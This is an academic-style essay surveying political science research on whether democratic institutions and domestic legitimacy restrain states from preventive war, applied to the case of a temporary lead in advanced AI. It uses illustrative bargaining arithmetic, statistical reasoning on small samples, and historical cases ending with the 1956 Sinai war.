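# Regime Type, Domestic Legitimacy and Restraint from Preventive War

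## What preventive war is and what might hold a government back

A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects a rival to grow stronger and would rather fight now than later. The rival does not have to be planning an attack. Historians have found this reasoning behind wars across nearly three thousand years, and it is central to several theories of why great powers fight. In 1992 the political scientist Randall Schweller argued that no democracy had ever started such a war. Scholars have since disputed whether regime type (the way a state chooses and removes its rulers) holds governments back, and if so, how. The dispute now extends to a new case, in which a government or a company may have much more capable AI than anyone else for some months or years, while knowing that others will catch up.

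### Preventive war, preemptive war and the limited strike

In *Preventive War*, the political scientist Jack Levy defines preventive war narrowly, as a state's use of military force to forestall an adverse shift in relative military power. The logic is "better now than later". A border or trade dispute may contribute, but the attacker's main concern is how strong the other side will become.

A state wages preemptive war, by contrast, when it believes that an attack is imminent and wants the advantage of striking first. According to Levy, leaders who preempt do not want a war but think they have no choice, while leaders who act preventively want one soon because they fear a worse one later. A rough test is to ask what would have happened if the attacker had waited a year. The target of a preemptive war would have struck by then, while the target of a preventive war would only have become stronger.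 People often confuse the two terms. Oscar Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, warns of a "pre-emptive war" to keep a rival from building superintelligent AI, which in Levy's terms would be preventive.

A limited preventive strike has the same motive as a preventive war but a narrower aim. It usually aims to destroy one capability that is about to cross a threshold, as when Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and a Syrian facility in 2007. Leaders considering a strike worry about how the target will respond, whether the raid will destroy enough, and how soon the target can rebuild. Levy notes that if the target can rebuild within a few years, the benefit may be too brief to be worth the risk. The attacker also can't ensure that the strike stays limited, because the target may respond by going to war.

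The side that wants a war does not always fire first. German leaders in 1914 wanted to block Russia's rise but insisted on letting Russia mobilise first, since a state that can blame its enemy for a war gains diplomatically and at home. Imperial Germany was not a democracy, so non-democratic governments can also worry about how a war will look to their own people.

Levy has doubts about the label "preventive war" because it names a war after one cause. Most wars have several, and Levy can think of no case in which the preventive motive alone was sufficient. Levy therefore uses the term for a strategy, or for a war whose primary cause was that motive. Counting preventive wars by regime type thus requires a judgement about how much the motive mattered in each case. The definition also excludes covert action, arms-building and the search for allies, which Levy treats as other means to the same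 end. With AI, sabotage and cyber operations might well be the likelier means, so a wider term is also useful. A disarming attack is the use of force, sabotage or cyber operations to remove a rival's ability to compete or retaliate.

### The commitment problem

War kills people and costs money, so there is usually some division of the stakes that would leave both sides better off than fighting over them. In *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Robert Powell compares the puzzle of why they don't agree on one to an old puzzle about labour strikes, in which a firm and a union both lose money before signing a contract they could have signed at the start.

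James Fearon set out the now-standard answers in 1995. One is that each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and has reason to bluff. The other is the commitment problem, in which a side that will be stronger later cannot make a binding promise now not to use that strength. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that one mechanism underlies several versions of this problem.

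Preventive war can happen when two states divide a stream of benefits and one of them is growing weaker relative to the other. Either state can fight at any time to lock in the share it expects to win, though fighting destroys part of the benefits. To keep the declining state from fighting, the rising state has to offer it at least as much as war would bring. The rising state can give up all of today's benefits, but it can't credibly promise to accept less in the future than it will then be able to get by force. If today's benefits plus the future share that the rising state can credibly promise are worth less than war to the declining state, the declining state fights while it is still strong.

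In symbols, let M₂(t) be what the declining state can lock in by fighting now and M₁(t+1) what the rising state will be able to lock in next period. Let B be the value of the whole stream, with each period's pie worth 1, and δ the weight that both sides put on the next period relative to this one. The declining state attacks if

M₂(t) > 1 + δ[B − M₁(t+1)].

Powell rearranges this to show that bargaining fails when the shift in power over one period is larger than the surplus the two sides save by not fighting. A large, rapid shift is therefore more likely to prevent a deal than a small or slow one.

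Preventive war does not require either side to be wicked or mistaken. The two states may understand each other perfectly, as they do in Powell's model. More information can even make war more likely. Britain went to war with Germany in 1939 because it had become surer, over the preceding months, that Hitler wanted something it would not concede.

Still, many power shifts have not led to war. Britain did not fight to stop the United States from overtaking it at the end of the nineteenth century, and the United States did not attack the Soviet Union or China to keep them from getting nuclear weapons. Levy lists conditions that strengthen the preventive motive: the decline is large, fast and permanent, the state has no other remedy such as new allies, and it expects to win without heavy losses if it acts now. Levy also points to sudden increases in military strength, such as those from a technological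 breakthrough, which the usual statistics on army size and steel production do not capture.

### Why a brief AI lead resembles decline

An AI lead means having, for a limited time, markedly more capable AI than any rival. A decisive strategic advantage is a much greater superiority, enough to impose one's will on all rivals and keep that position. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of military benefit that an AI leader might reach. With "subnuclear dominance" it could coerce rivals while their nuclear deterrents still worked, and with a "strategic monopoly" it could overturn the nuclear balance too. Of the two, only a strategic monopoly is clearly a decisive strategic advantage.

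Writers disagree about whether a state could turn a lead in AI into a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that the leader would have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, the security researcher Sam Winter-Levy called nuclear deterrence a key check on what even a technologically powerful state can impose. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, thinks that a large AI lead could remove that check. The essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner goes further, in a passage that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces, and finds it plausible that a lead of only months would be decisive. Delaney puts the chance that a country with sole possession of superintelligent AI would gain a decisive advantage above 50%.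 A reader who had also looked into the question put it below 10% in a reply under the post. With estimates this far apart, leaders' beliefs about whether a lead would be decisive may matter more than whether it would be, at least until a state tries to use one.

Most writing about AI and preventive war looks at the state that is behind, which fears that its rival is about to become unstoppable and considers striking first. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could reassure such a rival. But the state in front can also have a preventive motive if it expects to lose its lead. In the older theory, this state is the declining power because its relative strength is at its peak, however fast it is advancing in absolute terms. Imperial Germany was also growing quickly before 1914, but its generals feared the rise of Russia.

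A lead might expire for ordinary reasons, such as rivals' own research. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) also reports the view that espionage could make any advantage short-lived. Patell and Guest observe that rivals who expect an American advantage to be temporary need less reassurance, since they only have to get through the dangerous period. That seems right, but a temporary advantage also gives the leading state a reason to act sooner, because it could lose that advantage by waiting.

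The comparison fails if a small initial lead in AI compounds into a much larger one, a possibility Patell and Guest mention. A state that expected this would be a rising power, with strong reason to wait. The leading state therefore has a preventive motive only if it believes that its lead is big enough to use now and will be gone later.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose two states dispute a stake worth 1 in total. A tenth of that value lies in the present and nine tenths in the future. The leading state would win a war today with probability 0.9 and would lose 0.1 by fighting. War today is therefore worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 to it.

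If the leading state waits, its rival can let it keep all of today's stake, which contributes 0.1. Later, the odds in a war will be even and the rival's losses from fighting would be 0.2, so the rival could expect 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 from a war and will settle for no less. The leading state then keeps at most 0.7 of the future stake. Peace is therefore worth at most 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.73 to the leading state. Attacking now is worth 0.8, so it attacks.

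Both states would do better under a permanent split of 0.85 for the leading state and 0.15 for the rival than by fighting now, when the rival has only one chance in ten of winning. But both know in advance that the rival would break the agreement once it had caught up, because 0.15 would then be half of what it could get by fighting.

The domestic political cost of an attack is what a leader expects to lose at home by attacking, in votes, office or legal standing. If nobody at home could trace the attack to the government, this cost would fall towards zero. In this example, any domestic political cost above 0.07 reverses the choice to attack. That threshold is small, less than the cost of the war itself, because the two options are close in value. The table shows how quickly this changes with the size of the expected decline.

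| Rival's chance of winning a later war | Most the leading state keeps of the future stake | Most that peace is worth | Domestic cost needed to stop the attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.91 | none |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.73 | above 0.07 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.55 | above 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.37 | above 0.43 |

A leading state that expects to stay well ahead needs no restraint, but modest political penalties are not enough to restrain one that expects to be overtaken. Patell and Guest see the same problem with public promises not to exploit a decisive advantage, because the potential gains are so large that the usual penalties for breaking a promise may seem trivial by comparison.

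The choice also depends on how much rulers value the future. With the other numbers as in the main example, rulers who put more than a third of the weight on the present would rather wait. Levy suggests that elections may encourage waiting by shortening leaders' horizons. A leader bears the political consequences of a war fought now, while a successor inherits those of delay. But Levy also cites psychological evidence that people take larger risks when they face losses, and that leaders take big gambles to keep the position they have. The arithmetic includes neither effect, and it treats the state and its leader as if they were the same.

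### Where the cost could come from

Voters are an obvious possible restraint on a government. Kant's argument, in the usual reading, is that the people who decide on war suffer more from it when they are also the ones who fight. Fearon (2008), in *A Simple Political Economy of Relations among Democracies and Autocracies*, notes that if this were the whole story, democracies should fight less with every kind of state, but apparently they are only less prone to fight one another.

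In Fearon's own model, voters have a reason to attack. Citizens of a democracy who would grant equal rights to anyone they conquered gain no loot from conquest. But a neighbouring dictator would gain by conquering and taxing them, so they must pay for an army every year to keep the dictator out. Winning a war would end that expense. The citizens may therefore want war, and an accountable leader who started one would be doing what they want.

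Voters can restrain a government from preventive war only if they know that it attacked, can remove the people responsible, and object to the attack. Patell and Guest doubt that the last condition would hold in the case of AI, because it is unclear whether Americans would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the United States seemed to benefit.

A legislature, unlike voters, can refuse a preventive war before it starts. To do so, it needs the executive to depend on its consent in practice as well as on paper, and its members need to learn of the plan in time, preferably from someone other than the people who want the war. A majority must also be willing to say no to a leader who may belong to their own party. If the executive can start the war first and report it later, members have to vote on whether to abandon a war already under way, which is much harder than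 voting not to start one.

For a prohibition on attacking without an imminent threat to stop a planned war, government lawyers, commanders or judges must treat it as binding on that plan, and either refuse to approve or carry out the plan or delay it. The rule must therefore be clear enough to apply to the case, and officials must be willing to obey it when their superiors would prefer otherwise. The prohibition may also deter a leader who expects to face a court one day.

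Allies can restrain an attacker that needs their help, but not one that can carry out the whole attack from its own territory or computers. Levy lists the expected behaviour of third states among the factors that determine the chance of winning. In the example, an ally that refused to provide bases or intelligence would lower that chance from 0.9, and a fall below 0.83 would be enough to keep the peace. This is a military constraint rather than a domestic one, though the two can overlap if voters or legislators dislike fighting alone.

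Norms may also restrain leaders, who may feel that preventive war is wrong or beneath their country. Levy cites work by the political scientist Scott Silverstone on the Rhineland crisis of 1936, when German troops entered a demilitarised zone and Britain and France did not attack. According to Silverstone, British and French leaders feared, among other things, that a preventive war would lack legitimacy at home even if it succeeded. Levy considers the argument important but thinks it needs more testing.

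To restrain a government, a norm against preventive war has to hold when people consider a particular enemy, and the American evidence on this is discouraging. Silverstone reports in the Carnegie Council's *The Ethical Limits to Preventive War* that 76% of respondents in November 2003 agreed that the United States should not attack states that pose no imminent threat. When the questions described specific threats, support for preventive war rose sharply. Silverstone concludes that the country has no general norm against preventive war, although a fair part of the public and of Congress thinks it illegitimate.

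### Stopping an attack and punishing one

Some of these restraints act before an attack and others after it. Restraint before the attack is anything that stops or delays the decision, such as a vote that the executive loses, a general who refuses to sign the order, or an ally that closes an airfield. It can work even on a leader who would gladly accept the political consequences of attacking. Punishment after the attack is the loss that the leader then suffers, such as defeat at the next election or a prosecution. It can prevent an attack only if the leader expects it.

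Punishment is also a weaker restraint if it falls only on leaders who lose. Levy reports strong evidence that democratic leaders are more likely than authoritarian ones to lose office after losing a war. But the leading state in the example expects to win nine times out of ten, so its leader would give a penalty for losing only a tenth of its full weight. That penalty would have to exceed 0.7, most of the stake, to deter the attack. A penalty imposed whether the attacker wins or loses would need to be only a little more than 0.07. Whether the threat of punishment restrains democracies from preventive war therefore depends a good deal on whether voters object to the attack itself or only to defeat.

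Foreign punishment has the same problem to an extreme degree. States usually hold one another to account through repeated dealings, but Delaney points out that other states would, by definition, be unable to punish one with a decisive strategic advantage. Its own voters and courts might still restrain it.

Delay does more to restrain a government when its lead is short-lived than it would in most wars. If legislative hearings or a legal review take long enough for the leading state's odds of winning to fall from 0.9 to 0.8, and it still expects even odds in the end, the attack is no longer worth making, even if nobody forbids it. But leaders can make the same calculation, and a procedure that might outlast the lead gives them a reason to bypass it.

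## Schweller's comparison of countries and the statistics since

Many dominant countries in decline have let a challenger overtake them, although a state that cared only about relative power would have attacked while it still had the advantage. In *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992), Schweller attributes this restraint to how the declining country is governed. He finds that leaders of declining authoritarian states preferred preventive war, and that no democracy ever started one.

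### What Schweller compared

Schweller studies power shifts between a leading state and a rising challenger. He requires that the leader expected the shift, even if the expectation turned out to be wrong. He counts a conflict as a war only if at least 1,000 people die in battle, a threshold from the Correlates of War project. The project's database lists 118 international wars between 1816 and 1980, of which 67 were between states. The other 51 were between a state and an opponent outside the state system, as colonial wars usually were. Schweller treats imperial control of a dependent territory as a different subject from competition between states.

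Schweller's definition of democracy includes political freedom, legal rights and a market economy, though the last two did not change the classification of any state. For voting rights, Schweller cites the political scientist Michael Doyle's threshold, which requires that at least 30% of men have the vote and that women get it within a generation of first demanding it.

A declining democracy's alternative to attacking depends on what kind of state is overtaking it. It accommodates another democracy, as Britain accommodated the United States. Against an authoritarian challenger, it looks for defensive allies or builds up its own strength (internal balancing). Schweller doesn't claim that every authoritarian state in decline attacks. In 1866, for example, France under Napoleon III stood aside while Prussia and Austria fought over who would lead Germany.

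Silverstone (2003), in *Can Democracies Initiate Preventive War?*, quotes the full historical claim that every preventive war by a great power, from Sparta's war against Athens to Nazi Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union, was started by a nondemocratic state. The limit to great powers is important because it excludes most of the world's democracies.

Schweller also looks closely at a few cases, including France's inaction in the Rhineland crisis of 1936. Anthony Eden, then British foreign secretary, later wrote that nobody in Britain was prepared to use force either. Between 1945 and 1954 the United States did not attack the Soviet Union as it acquired atomic and then thermonuclear weapons. President Truman told Americans that preventive war was a weapon of dictators, and in 1950 he dismissed the head of the Air War College, Orvil Anderson, who had publicly argued for a preventive war.

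Neither case clearly shows that democracy was the reason. Schweller cites a dissenting historian, Stephen Schuker, who argues that by 1936 Germany was already far stronger than Britain and France combined. If so, the chance to fight on good terms had gone, and a French dictator might not have attacked either. Williamson Murray, another historian cited in Schweller's notes, thinks the Allies could have won as late as 1938. Truman's words are better evidence of what a president thought Americans wanted to hear than of why the United States did not attack.

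Israel is a harder case for the theory because it is a democracy, yet Schweller's own notes mention the preventive aspects of its 1982 war in Lebanon. According to the same notes, Israeli military spending averaged almost half of the national budget between 1966 and 1975. Voters who live under that kind of threat may not share the reluctance of voters in safer countries. The restraint that Schweller attributes to democracy could therefore come partly from the safety in which most large democracies have lived.

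### Consent, costs and morals

Schweller starts from Kant's argument that citizens are reluctant to bear the burdens of war. Persuading them to support a preventive war is especially hard because nobody has attacked, and the promised benefit is avoiding a worse war later. Silverstone points out that a leader who was right about the danger could never prove it, since the later war would not happen.

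A legislature can refuse to approve a preventive war that the public is reluctant to fight. The American diplomat George Kennan gave a different constitutional reason for restraint, one that did not depend on public opinion. He thought that a preventive war required secret deliberation and quick decisions, and that the American system involved too many people in separate branches of government for either. This obstacle is smaller if a few officials can plan and order the attack by themselves.

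The other part of the explanation is moral. According to Schweller, citizens of countries founded on individual liberty are repelled by killing soldiers, and in a nuclear war millions of civilians, merely on the assumption that future safety requires it. A democracy's policies must eventually conform to its citizens' values, so its leaders can't ignore this feeling for long.

If voters object to the costs of preventive war, they should oppose war with a strong opponent much more than war with a weak one. If they object morally to killing people who have not attacked, the target's weakness should make no difference, or should make the attack look worse. Schweller claims only that democratic opinion and institutions work against preventive war on strong opponents. This limit makes sense if voters object mainly to the costs, but it is hard to explain if their objections are mainly moral.

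Silverstone's related criticism is that a desire to avoid losses gives voters a reason to oppose wars in general, but does not explain why they would treat preventive war differently. The moral argument would explain it, but scholars had very little systematic evidence of how many citizens held such a view. If losses are what matter, restraint weakens as the expected losses from an attack fall. A state with a large enough lead in AI might regard even a rival with a big army as a weak opponent.

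A public's reluctance to make sacrifices can also undermine the alternatives to war. Stanley Baldwin, the British prime minister in 1935, later told the House of Commons that nothing would have made losing the election more certain than asking the country to rearm against Germany. Schweller's theory says that a democracy facing an authoritarian challenger will look for allies or strengthen itself, but Baldwin believed that voters would not pay for rearmament either. The public can therefore keep a democracy from attacking without making it respond to the danger in another way.

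### How much depends on the definitions

The claim that democracies do not start preventive wars does not cover several attacks that might seem to refute it. Israel's raid on an Iraqi reactor in 1981 killed far fewer than 1,000 people. Israel was not a great power when it attacked Egypt in 1956, and Iraq was not a strong opponent when the United States invaded in 2003. Just before that invasion, Silverstone thought it would be the first preventive war a democracy had fought.

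These exclusions are reasonable if the aim is to explain wars between great powers, but the result may not apply to other kinds of attack, such as air raids or cyber operations. A cyber operation that wrecked a rival's data centres might kill nobody, so democracies could carry out many of them without any being counted against their historical record.

Which countries count as democracies is also somewhat open to argument. Imperial Germany elected its parliament by male suffrage, so it would pass a test that looked only at men's voting rights. But the Kaiser appointed the chancellor, and the parliament could not remove him. Most scholars therefore classify Germany as authoritarian. That seems right to me given who controlled the decision for war in 1914, but it means the comparison measures more than voting.

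The long historical record adds less evidence than it appears to, because there were hardly any democratic great powers for most of the time between Sparta and Hitler. Authoritarian states would therefore have started nearly all preventive wars whatever the effect of regime type. Suppose, with invented numbers, that democracies made up a tenth of all great powers in decline and were exactly as likely to attack as the rest. The chance that non-democracies started all of ten preventive wars would then be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If democracies made up a quarter, it would be about 6%. To tell whether regime type matters, researchers also need a list of the occasions when a preventive war might have happened and did not.

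### What a record without wars can show

Suppose that a declining democracy starts a preventive war with probability p each time it has the opportunity, and that the opportunities are independent of one another. The chance that n of them pass without a war is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This limit is the highest rate of attack compatible, at 95% confidence, with a record of no attacks. With 10 opportunities it is about 26%, so ten peaceful cases would not quite rule out that democracies start preventive wars in one case out of four. With 30 opportunities the limit falls to about 9.5%.

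| Opportunities, all peaceful | Highest rate compatible with the record | Chance of this record if the true rate is 10% | Chance of this record if the true rate is 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 45% | 59% | 33% |
| 10 | 26% | 35% | 11% |
| 20 | 14% | 12% | 1% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 4% | 0.1% |

Whether such a record sets democracies apart depends on how often authoritarian great powers attack in the same position. If they attack half the time, ten peaceful democratic cases would be remarkable, because states with that rate of attack would produce ten peaceful cases in a row only about once in a thousand tries. The democratic record would be unremarkable if authoritarian powers attacked only one time in ten. The authoritarian cases should include France in 1866 and the Soviet Union in the 1980s. The Soviet Union declined and then collapsed without attacking the United States, although nuclear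 weapons gave it a strong reason not to.

The number of real opportunities is probably closer to the top of the table than to the bottom. Britain's acceptance of American power is a weak test, because Schweller's theory attributes it partly to the challenger being a democracy. Better tests are cases in which a democratic great power feared an authoritarian rival, most obviously Britain before 1914, Britain and France in the 1930s, and the United States after 1945. If these count as three opportunities, the record is compatible with a rate of attack as high as 63%.

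Counting years instead of rivalries makes the sample bigger without adding much information. During ten peaceful years between the United States and the Soviet Union, the same few leaders, with the same weapons and worries, made the decision each year, so the decade is closer to one observation than to ten. Those ten years would also be compatible with a 26% chance of attack each year, although a rivalry with that annual risk would have a 95% chance of ending in war within the decade.

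Counting a single disputed war, such as the invasion of Iraq, can also change the result considerably. With one war in ten opportunities instead of none, the upper limit rises from 26% to 39%.

The peaceful cases also have other possible explanations. Levy reports that British leaders in the mid-1930s expected Germany's advantage to be temporary, and he considers this critical to their choice of appeasement. The United States after 1945 is probably the best single piece of evidence for Schweller, though it is only one case. Levy cites the political scientist Dale Copeland, who argues that preventive war is more likely when two powers stand far above the rest, because the declining one is less able to find allies and has less to fear from third parties. The United States was in that position and could see its nuclear monopoly ending, but it still did not attack.

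Levy concludes that it is too strong to say democracies "never" make preventive attacks, but that the weaker claim that they are more constrained than other states is plausible and deserves a test. Cordell Hull, Roosevelt's secretary of state, had similarly observed that democracies make such attacks only "with great difficulty".

There are too few great powers to test the weaker claim. Suppose that authoritarian states attack in 10% of serious declines and democracies in 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need more than 400 declines for each type of state. Statistical studies therefore use larger sets of countries and events more common than preventive war. This gives them more cases, but ones less like those Schweller was trying to explain.

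### Do expected power shifts lead to war?

A restraint on preventive war matters only if states are tempted to fight one. In *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War*, Lemke (2003) noted that nobody had measured how common the preventive motive was in general or whether it made war more likely. Lemke found that the motive was often present when states fought but had no consistent effect on the probability of war.

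These results are compatible. If a power shift precedes half of all wars but also half of all peaceful years, knowing about the shift doesn't help predict war. Historians who start from wars and work backwards will often find a preventive motive, but they will miss the many times a state had the same motive and didn't attack. If Lemke is right, the usual rate of attack is low for every kind of government, so the peaceful record of a few democracies is less surprising.

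The result may also reflect how hard it is to measure what leaders feared, because the usual statistics miss the sudden jumps in strength that Levy describes. Japan, for example, worried in 1904 about the completion of the Trans-Siberian Railway, and Israel worried in 1955 about Czech arms sales to Egypt. Tests based on the usual statistics could easily show no effect from the preventive motive even if it had influenced leaders' decisions.

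In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015), Bell and Johnson built a statistical model to forecast each state's future power. They used the forecasts to approximate leaders' expectations, which they couldn't observe. Looking at pairs of states, they found that the more one state's expected chance of winning a future war rose, the more likely the other was to attack it.

This is what we would expect from the commitment problem, and it is better evidence than a comparison of past and present strength. Leaders in 1904 or 1938 did not have Bell and Johnson's model, and some will have expected something quite different. But such errors would normally hide a real effect more often than create a false one.

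Neither result shows whether democracies resist the temptation better than other states. To find that out, a researcher would have to let the effect of a power shift differ by regime. In a simple version,

log odds of attack = a + bS + cD + d(S × D),

where S is the expected power shift against the potential attacker and D is 1 if that state is a democracy and 0 if it is not. The effect of the shift is b for a non-democracy and b + d for a democracy. Schweller's theory requires d to be negative and large enough to cancel most of b. A negative c would show only that democracies start fewer wars in general, which is a different claim.

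### Are democracies more peaceful in general?

Most researchers who have compared regimes report the pattern that Fearon noted: democracies almost never fight one another, but take part in wars about as often as other states do. In his notes, Schweller quotes an early version of the first half from Zeev Maoz and Nasrin Abdolali, who studied conflicts from 1816 to 1976. The political scientist Rudolph Rummel disputes the second half. He concedes that reviewers of the field saw little difference in overall war involvement, but argues that they misread the studies and that democracies are the most peaceful regimes.

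Part of this disagreement is about what to count. A tally of wars gives a conflict with 1,001 deaths the same weight as a world war. It also includes the victim of an invasion as a participant, so Belgium's involvement in war in 1940 counts against democracy even though Belgium did not start the war. Democracies could therefore be involved in wars as often as other states but start fewer of them, which weakens Fearon's objection to Kant but does not remove it.

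Weitsman and Shambaugh (2002), in *International Systems, Domestic Structures, and Risk*, reported results more favourable to Schweller. They combined a measure of states' willingness to take risks with data on wars and regimes, and found that democracies were more risk-averse whatever their strategic situation. States moving from autocracy to democracy took more risks than stable states. Some components of democracy were associated with more risk-taking and others with less.

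A cautious state may well prefer not to gamble on a preventive war, but Levy points out that waiting is also a gamble, because nobody knows how far the state will decline or what the rival will do with its strength. Risk aversion favours peace only as long as leaders think waiting is the safer choice. A government that believed its rival was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage might think war was safer.

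### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Attacks on nuclear programmes offer a closer comparison, since a state that destroys a reactor is usually trying to stop a specific power shift. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which one state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. A state could count as having seriously considered an attack if a leader or cabinet minister privately advocated one.

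Fuhrmann and Kreps found that the decision to attack depended mainly on how threatened the potential attacker felt. States were more likely to attack, or to consider it, when they believed the other side might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively once it had them. Fear of military retaliation and international condemnation did not deter them in the way earlier writers had supposed, and they would accept a good deal of both if the threat seemed serious enough.

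The regime type that matters in their account is the target's. In an article for Good Authority, a site where political scientists explain their research, they suggest that authoritarian states' nuclear programmes attract attacks because leaders who don't answer to legislatures, courts or the public look more likely to use or threaten to use a bomb. They think such fears tend to be overblown, but policymakers hold them anyway. President Kennedy, for instance, worried that China's form of government would make it more aggressive if it had nuclear weapons.

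This fits one half of Schweller's theory, that a challenger's regime affects how others respond to it. It is hard to reconcile with the other half, because a democracy that regards an authoritarian rival as irresponsible has another reason to attack and a ready-made explanation for voters.

The list of attackers does not suggest that democracies hold back from limited strikes. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann describes American cruise missile strikes on an Iraqi enrichment plant in January 1993, an American and British bombing campaign against Iraqi weapons programmes in December 1998, and two surprise Israeli raids. Not all of these were purely preventive. The 1993 strikes were meant to punish Iraq for obstructing inspectors, and the 1998 campaign seems to have hit only one site of nuclear relevance. Authoritarian Iraq also attacked Iranian reactors, but it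 did so during the war of the 1980s, while Israel, a democracy, carried out its surprise raids in peacetime.

The data combine attacks with plans, which limits what they can show about domestic restraint. If voters or legislators stop attacks, democracies should carry out a smaller share of their plans than other states do, but the combined data hide that difference. Fuhrmann and Kreps separated plans from attacks when they wrote about Iran. They were not surprised that Israel and the United States were considering a strike, but thought an attack less likely than press coverage implied. Both countries attacked Iran in 2025.

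### Autocrats who can lose their jobs

Schweller's comparison puts all authoritarian governments in one group. Jessica Weeks divides them in *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), and her results suggest that elections may not be essential to restraint. She sorts authoritarian regimes into four types, based on whether anyone inside the regime can punish the leader and whether the regime is civilian or military. In a "machine", civilian party officials can hold the leader to account, and in a "junta", military officers can. A "boss" is a civilian ruler whom nobody can easily remove, and a "strongman" is a military one.

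Like voters, these insiders restrain leaders from going to war only if they dislike war themselves. Civilian officials tend to be more sceptical of force than officers are, so Weeks expects machines to be more cautious than juntas. Personal dictators have no insiders who can restrain them. Weeks adds that the route to personal power also tends to select people unusually willing to use force.

Weeks tested this on the initiation of military disputes, which include threats and shows of force as well as wars. Autocracies differed substantially from one another, and civilian regimes with powerful elites were no more belligerent overall than democracies. The Soviet Union after Stalin was such a regime. Its leaders did not face voters, but Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964, and his successors knew the same could happen to them.

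If the same pattern holds for preventive war, the restraint Schweller identified is real but not limited to democracies. It depends on a leader fearing people who can end his career and who don't want the war, and voters are only one such group. Outsiders would then learn rather little from the label "authoritarian", and a country could lose its restraint without any change in its constitution if one person escaped the control of colleagues.

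This evidence calls for caution because a border skirmish is very different from a war to stop a rival's rise. Party officials who dislike skirmishes might accept a preventive war if they thought the regime's survival was at stake. Military governments may also be more common in dangerous regions, where disputes would break out whoever was in charge. If so, geography would explain some of the apparent effect of military rule. Some authoritarian restraint also has nothing to do with fear of removal. Bismarck rejected preventive war because he did not think he could know the future well enough to justify one, and he hardly faced removal by voters, though the king could dismiss him.

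### Why some democracies start more conflicts than others

Democracies also differ from one another in how often they start disputes. Minnich's 2004 doctoral dissertation, *Are Some Democracies More Dangerous Than Others?*, compared 29 democracies between 1945 and 1992. France and Britain were five times as likely as Germany or Italy to start an international dispute. Portugal and Australia were at least twice as likely as Spain or Belgium, and ten times as likely as Austria or Denmark. Scholars generally rate all of these countries as equally democratic for those years, so their level of democracy can't explain the differences.

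Some of the reasons are clear. France and Britain had colonies to hold or withdraw from and armed forces that could operate far from home, while the victors of the Second World War had disarmed Germany and Italy. But Minnich also found that governments started fewer conflicts when they faced a strong opposition in the legislature, and more when the opposition was weak or the cabinet was a large coalition.

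The result for coalitions is unexpected because political scientists commonly think policy becomes harder to change as more parties have to agree to it. That would make a five-party cabinet less likely to start a war than a one-party cabinet. Minnich argues that coalition partners can block a war but have little desire to, because they share an interest in the government's success. Opposition parties do want to block it, but can only do so if they have enough seats.

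This is evidence for a restraint found in democracies, but the restraint depends on the balance of seats, so a country may become easier to take to war after an election even though its constitution hasn't changed. Minnich's data also cover disputes of all kinds, most of which the opposition could read about in the newspapers, so they provide little evidence about attacks planned in secret.

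## Case records of attacks launched and attacks considered

Israel, Britain and France planned their 1956 attack on Egypt in secret, and the Israeli parliament had no chance to vote on it beforehand. The number of opposition seats does little to explain a decision like that. Historians can learn more from minutes, letters and intelligence assessments, which can reveal what leaders feared, what else they wanted, and why others with similar fears did not attack. The reasons leaders give may still differ from their real ones. A president may publicly give a moral reason for a decision made on military grounds, and an adviser who morally objects to an attack may tell the generals only that it won't work.

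### Sinai, 1956

In September 1955 Egypt agreed to buy a large quantity of weapons from Czechoslovakia. In *The Gates of Gaza* (reviewed in Middle East Quarterly), the Israeli historian Mordechai Bar-On traces the 1956 war to this deal, which greatly strengthened Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser. Israeli leaders believed that a "second round" of war with Egypt was coming anyway, and they had asked France and the United States for arms without success. *Democracy and Preventive War* (Levy and Gochal 2001) uses Israel's 1956 attack on Egypt as its test case.

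Even so, Israel's leaders waited more than a year to attack. In late 1955 the Israeli cabinet rejected a plan, backed by Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion, to seize the Strait of Tiran, which Egypt had closed to Israeli ships. Ben-Gurion also feared Egyptian air raids on Israeli cities and did not want to fight without a great power's help. That help became available after Nasser nationalised the Suez Canal Company in July 1956, which gave Britain and France their own reasons for war. Israel attacked on 29 October, the British and French air forces joined two days later, and their troops landed on 5 November (Golani 2010, *The Sinai War and Suez Crisis, 1956-7*).

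The cabinet's refusal did restrain Israel before the attack, but that restraint depended on who its members were. In June 1956 Ben-Gurion forced out the foreign minister, Moshe Sharett, who had led the opposition to war. Israel waited for a partner mostly as a military precaution, and a dictator with the same small air force might have waited too.

Scholars usually explain the attack by Israel's fear that Egypt was about to strike, which would make it a preemptive war. Laron's *Logic dictates that they may attack when they feel they can win* uses Czechoslovak and Soviet reports to show that the Egyptian army was having serious trouble absorbing its new weapons. If Israeli leaders knew this, they had little reason to expect an attack soon. It would still have been a good moment for a preventive war, because Egypt couldn't yet use the weapons well. But France had begun large arms deliveries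 to Israel that summer, so the military balance was no longer shifting so clearly against Israel. Israel's preventive motive was probably strongest in the autumn of 1955, a year before its best opportunity.

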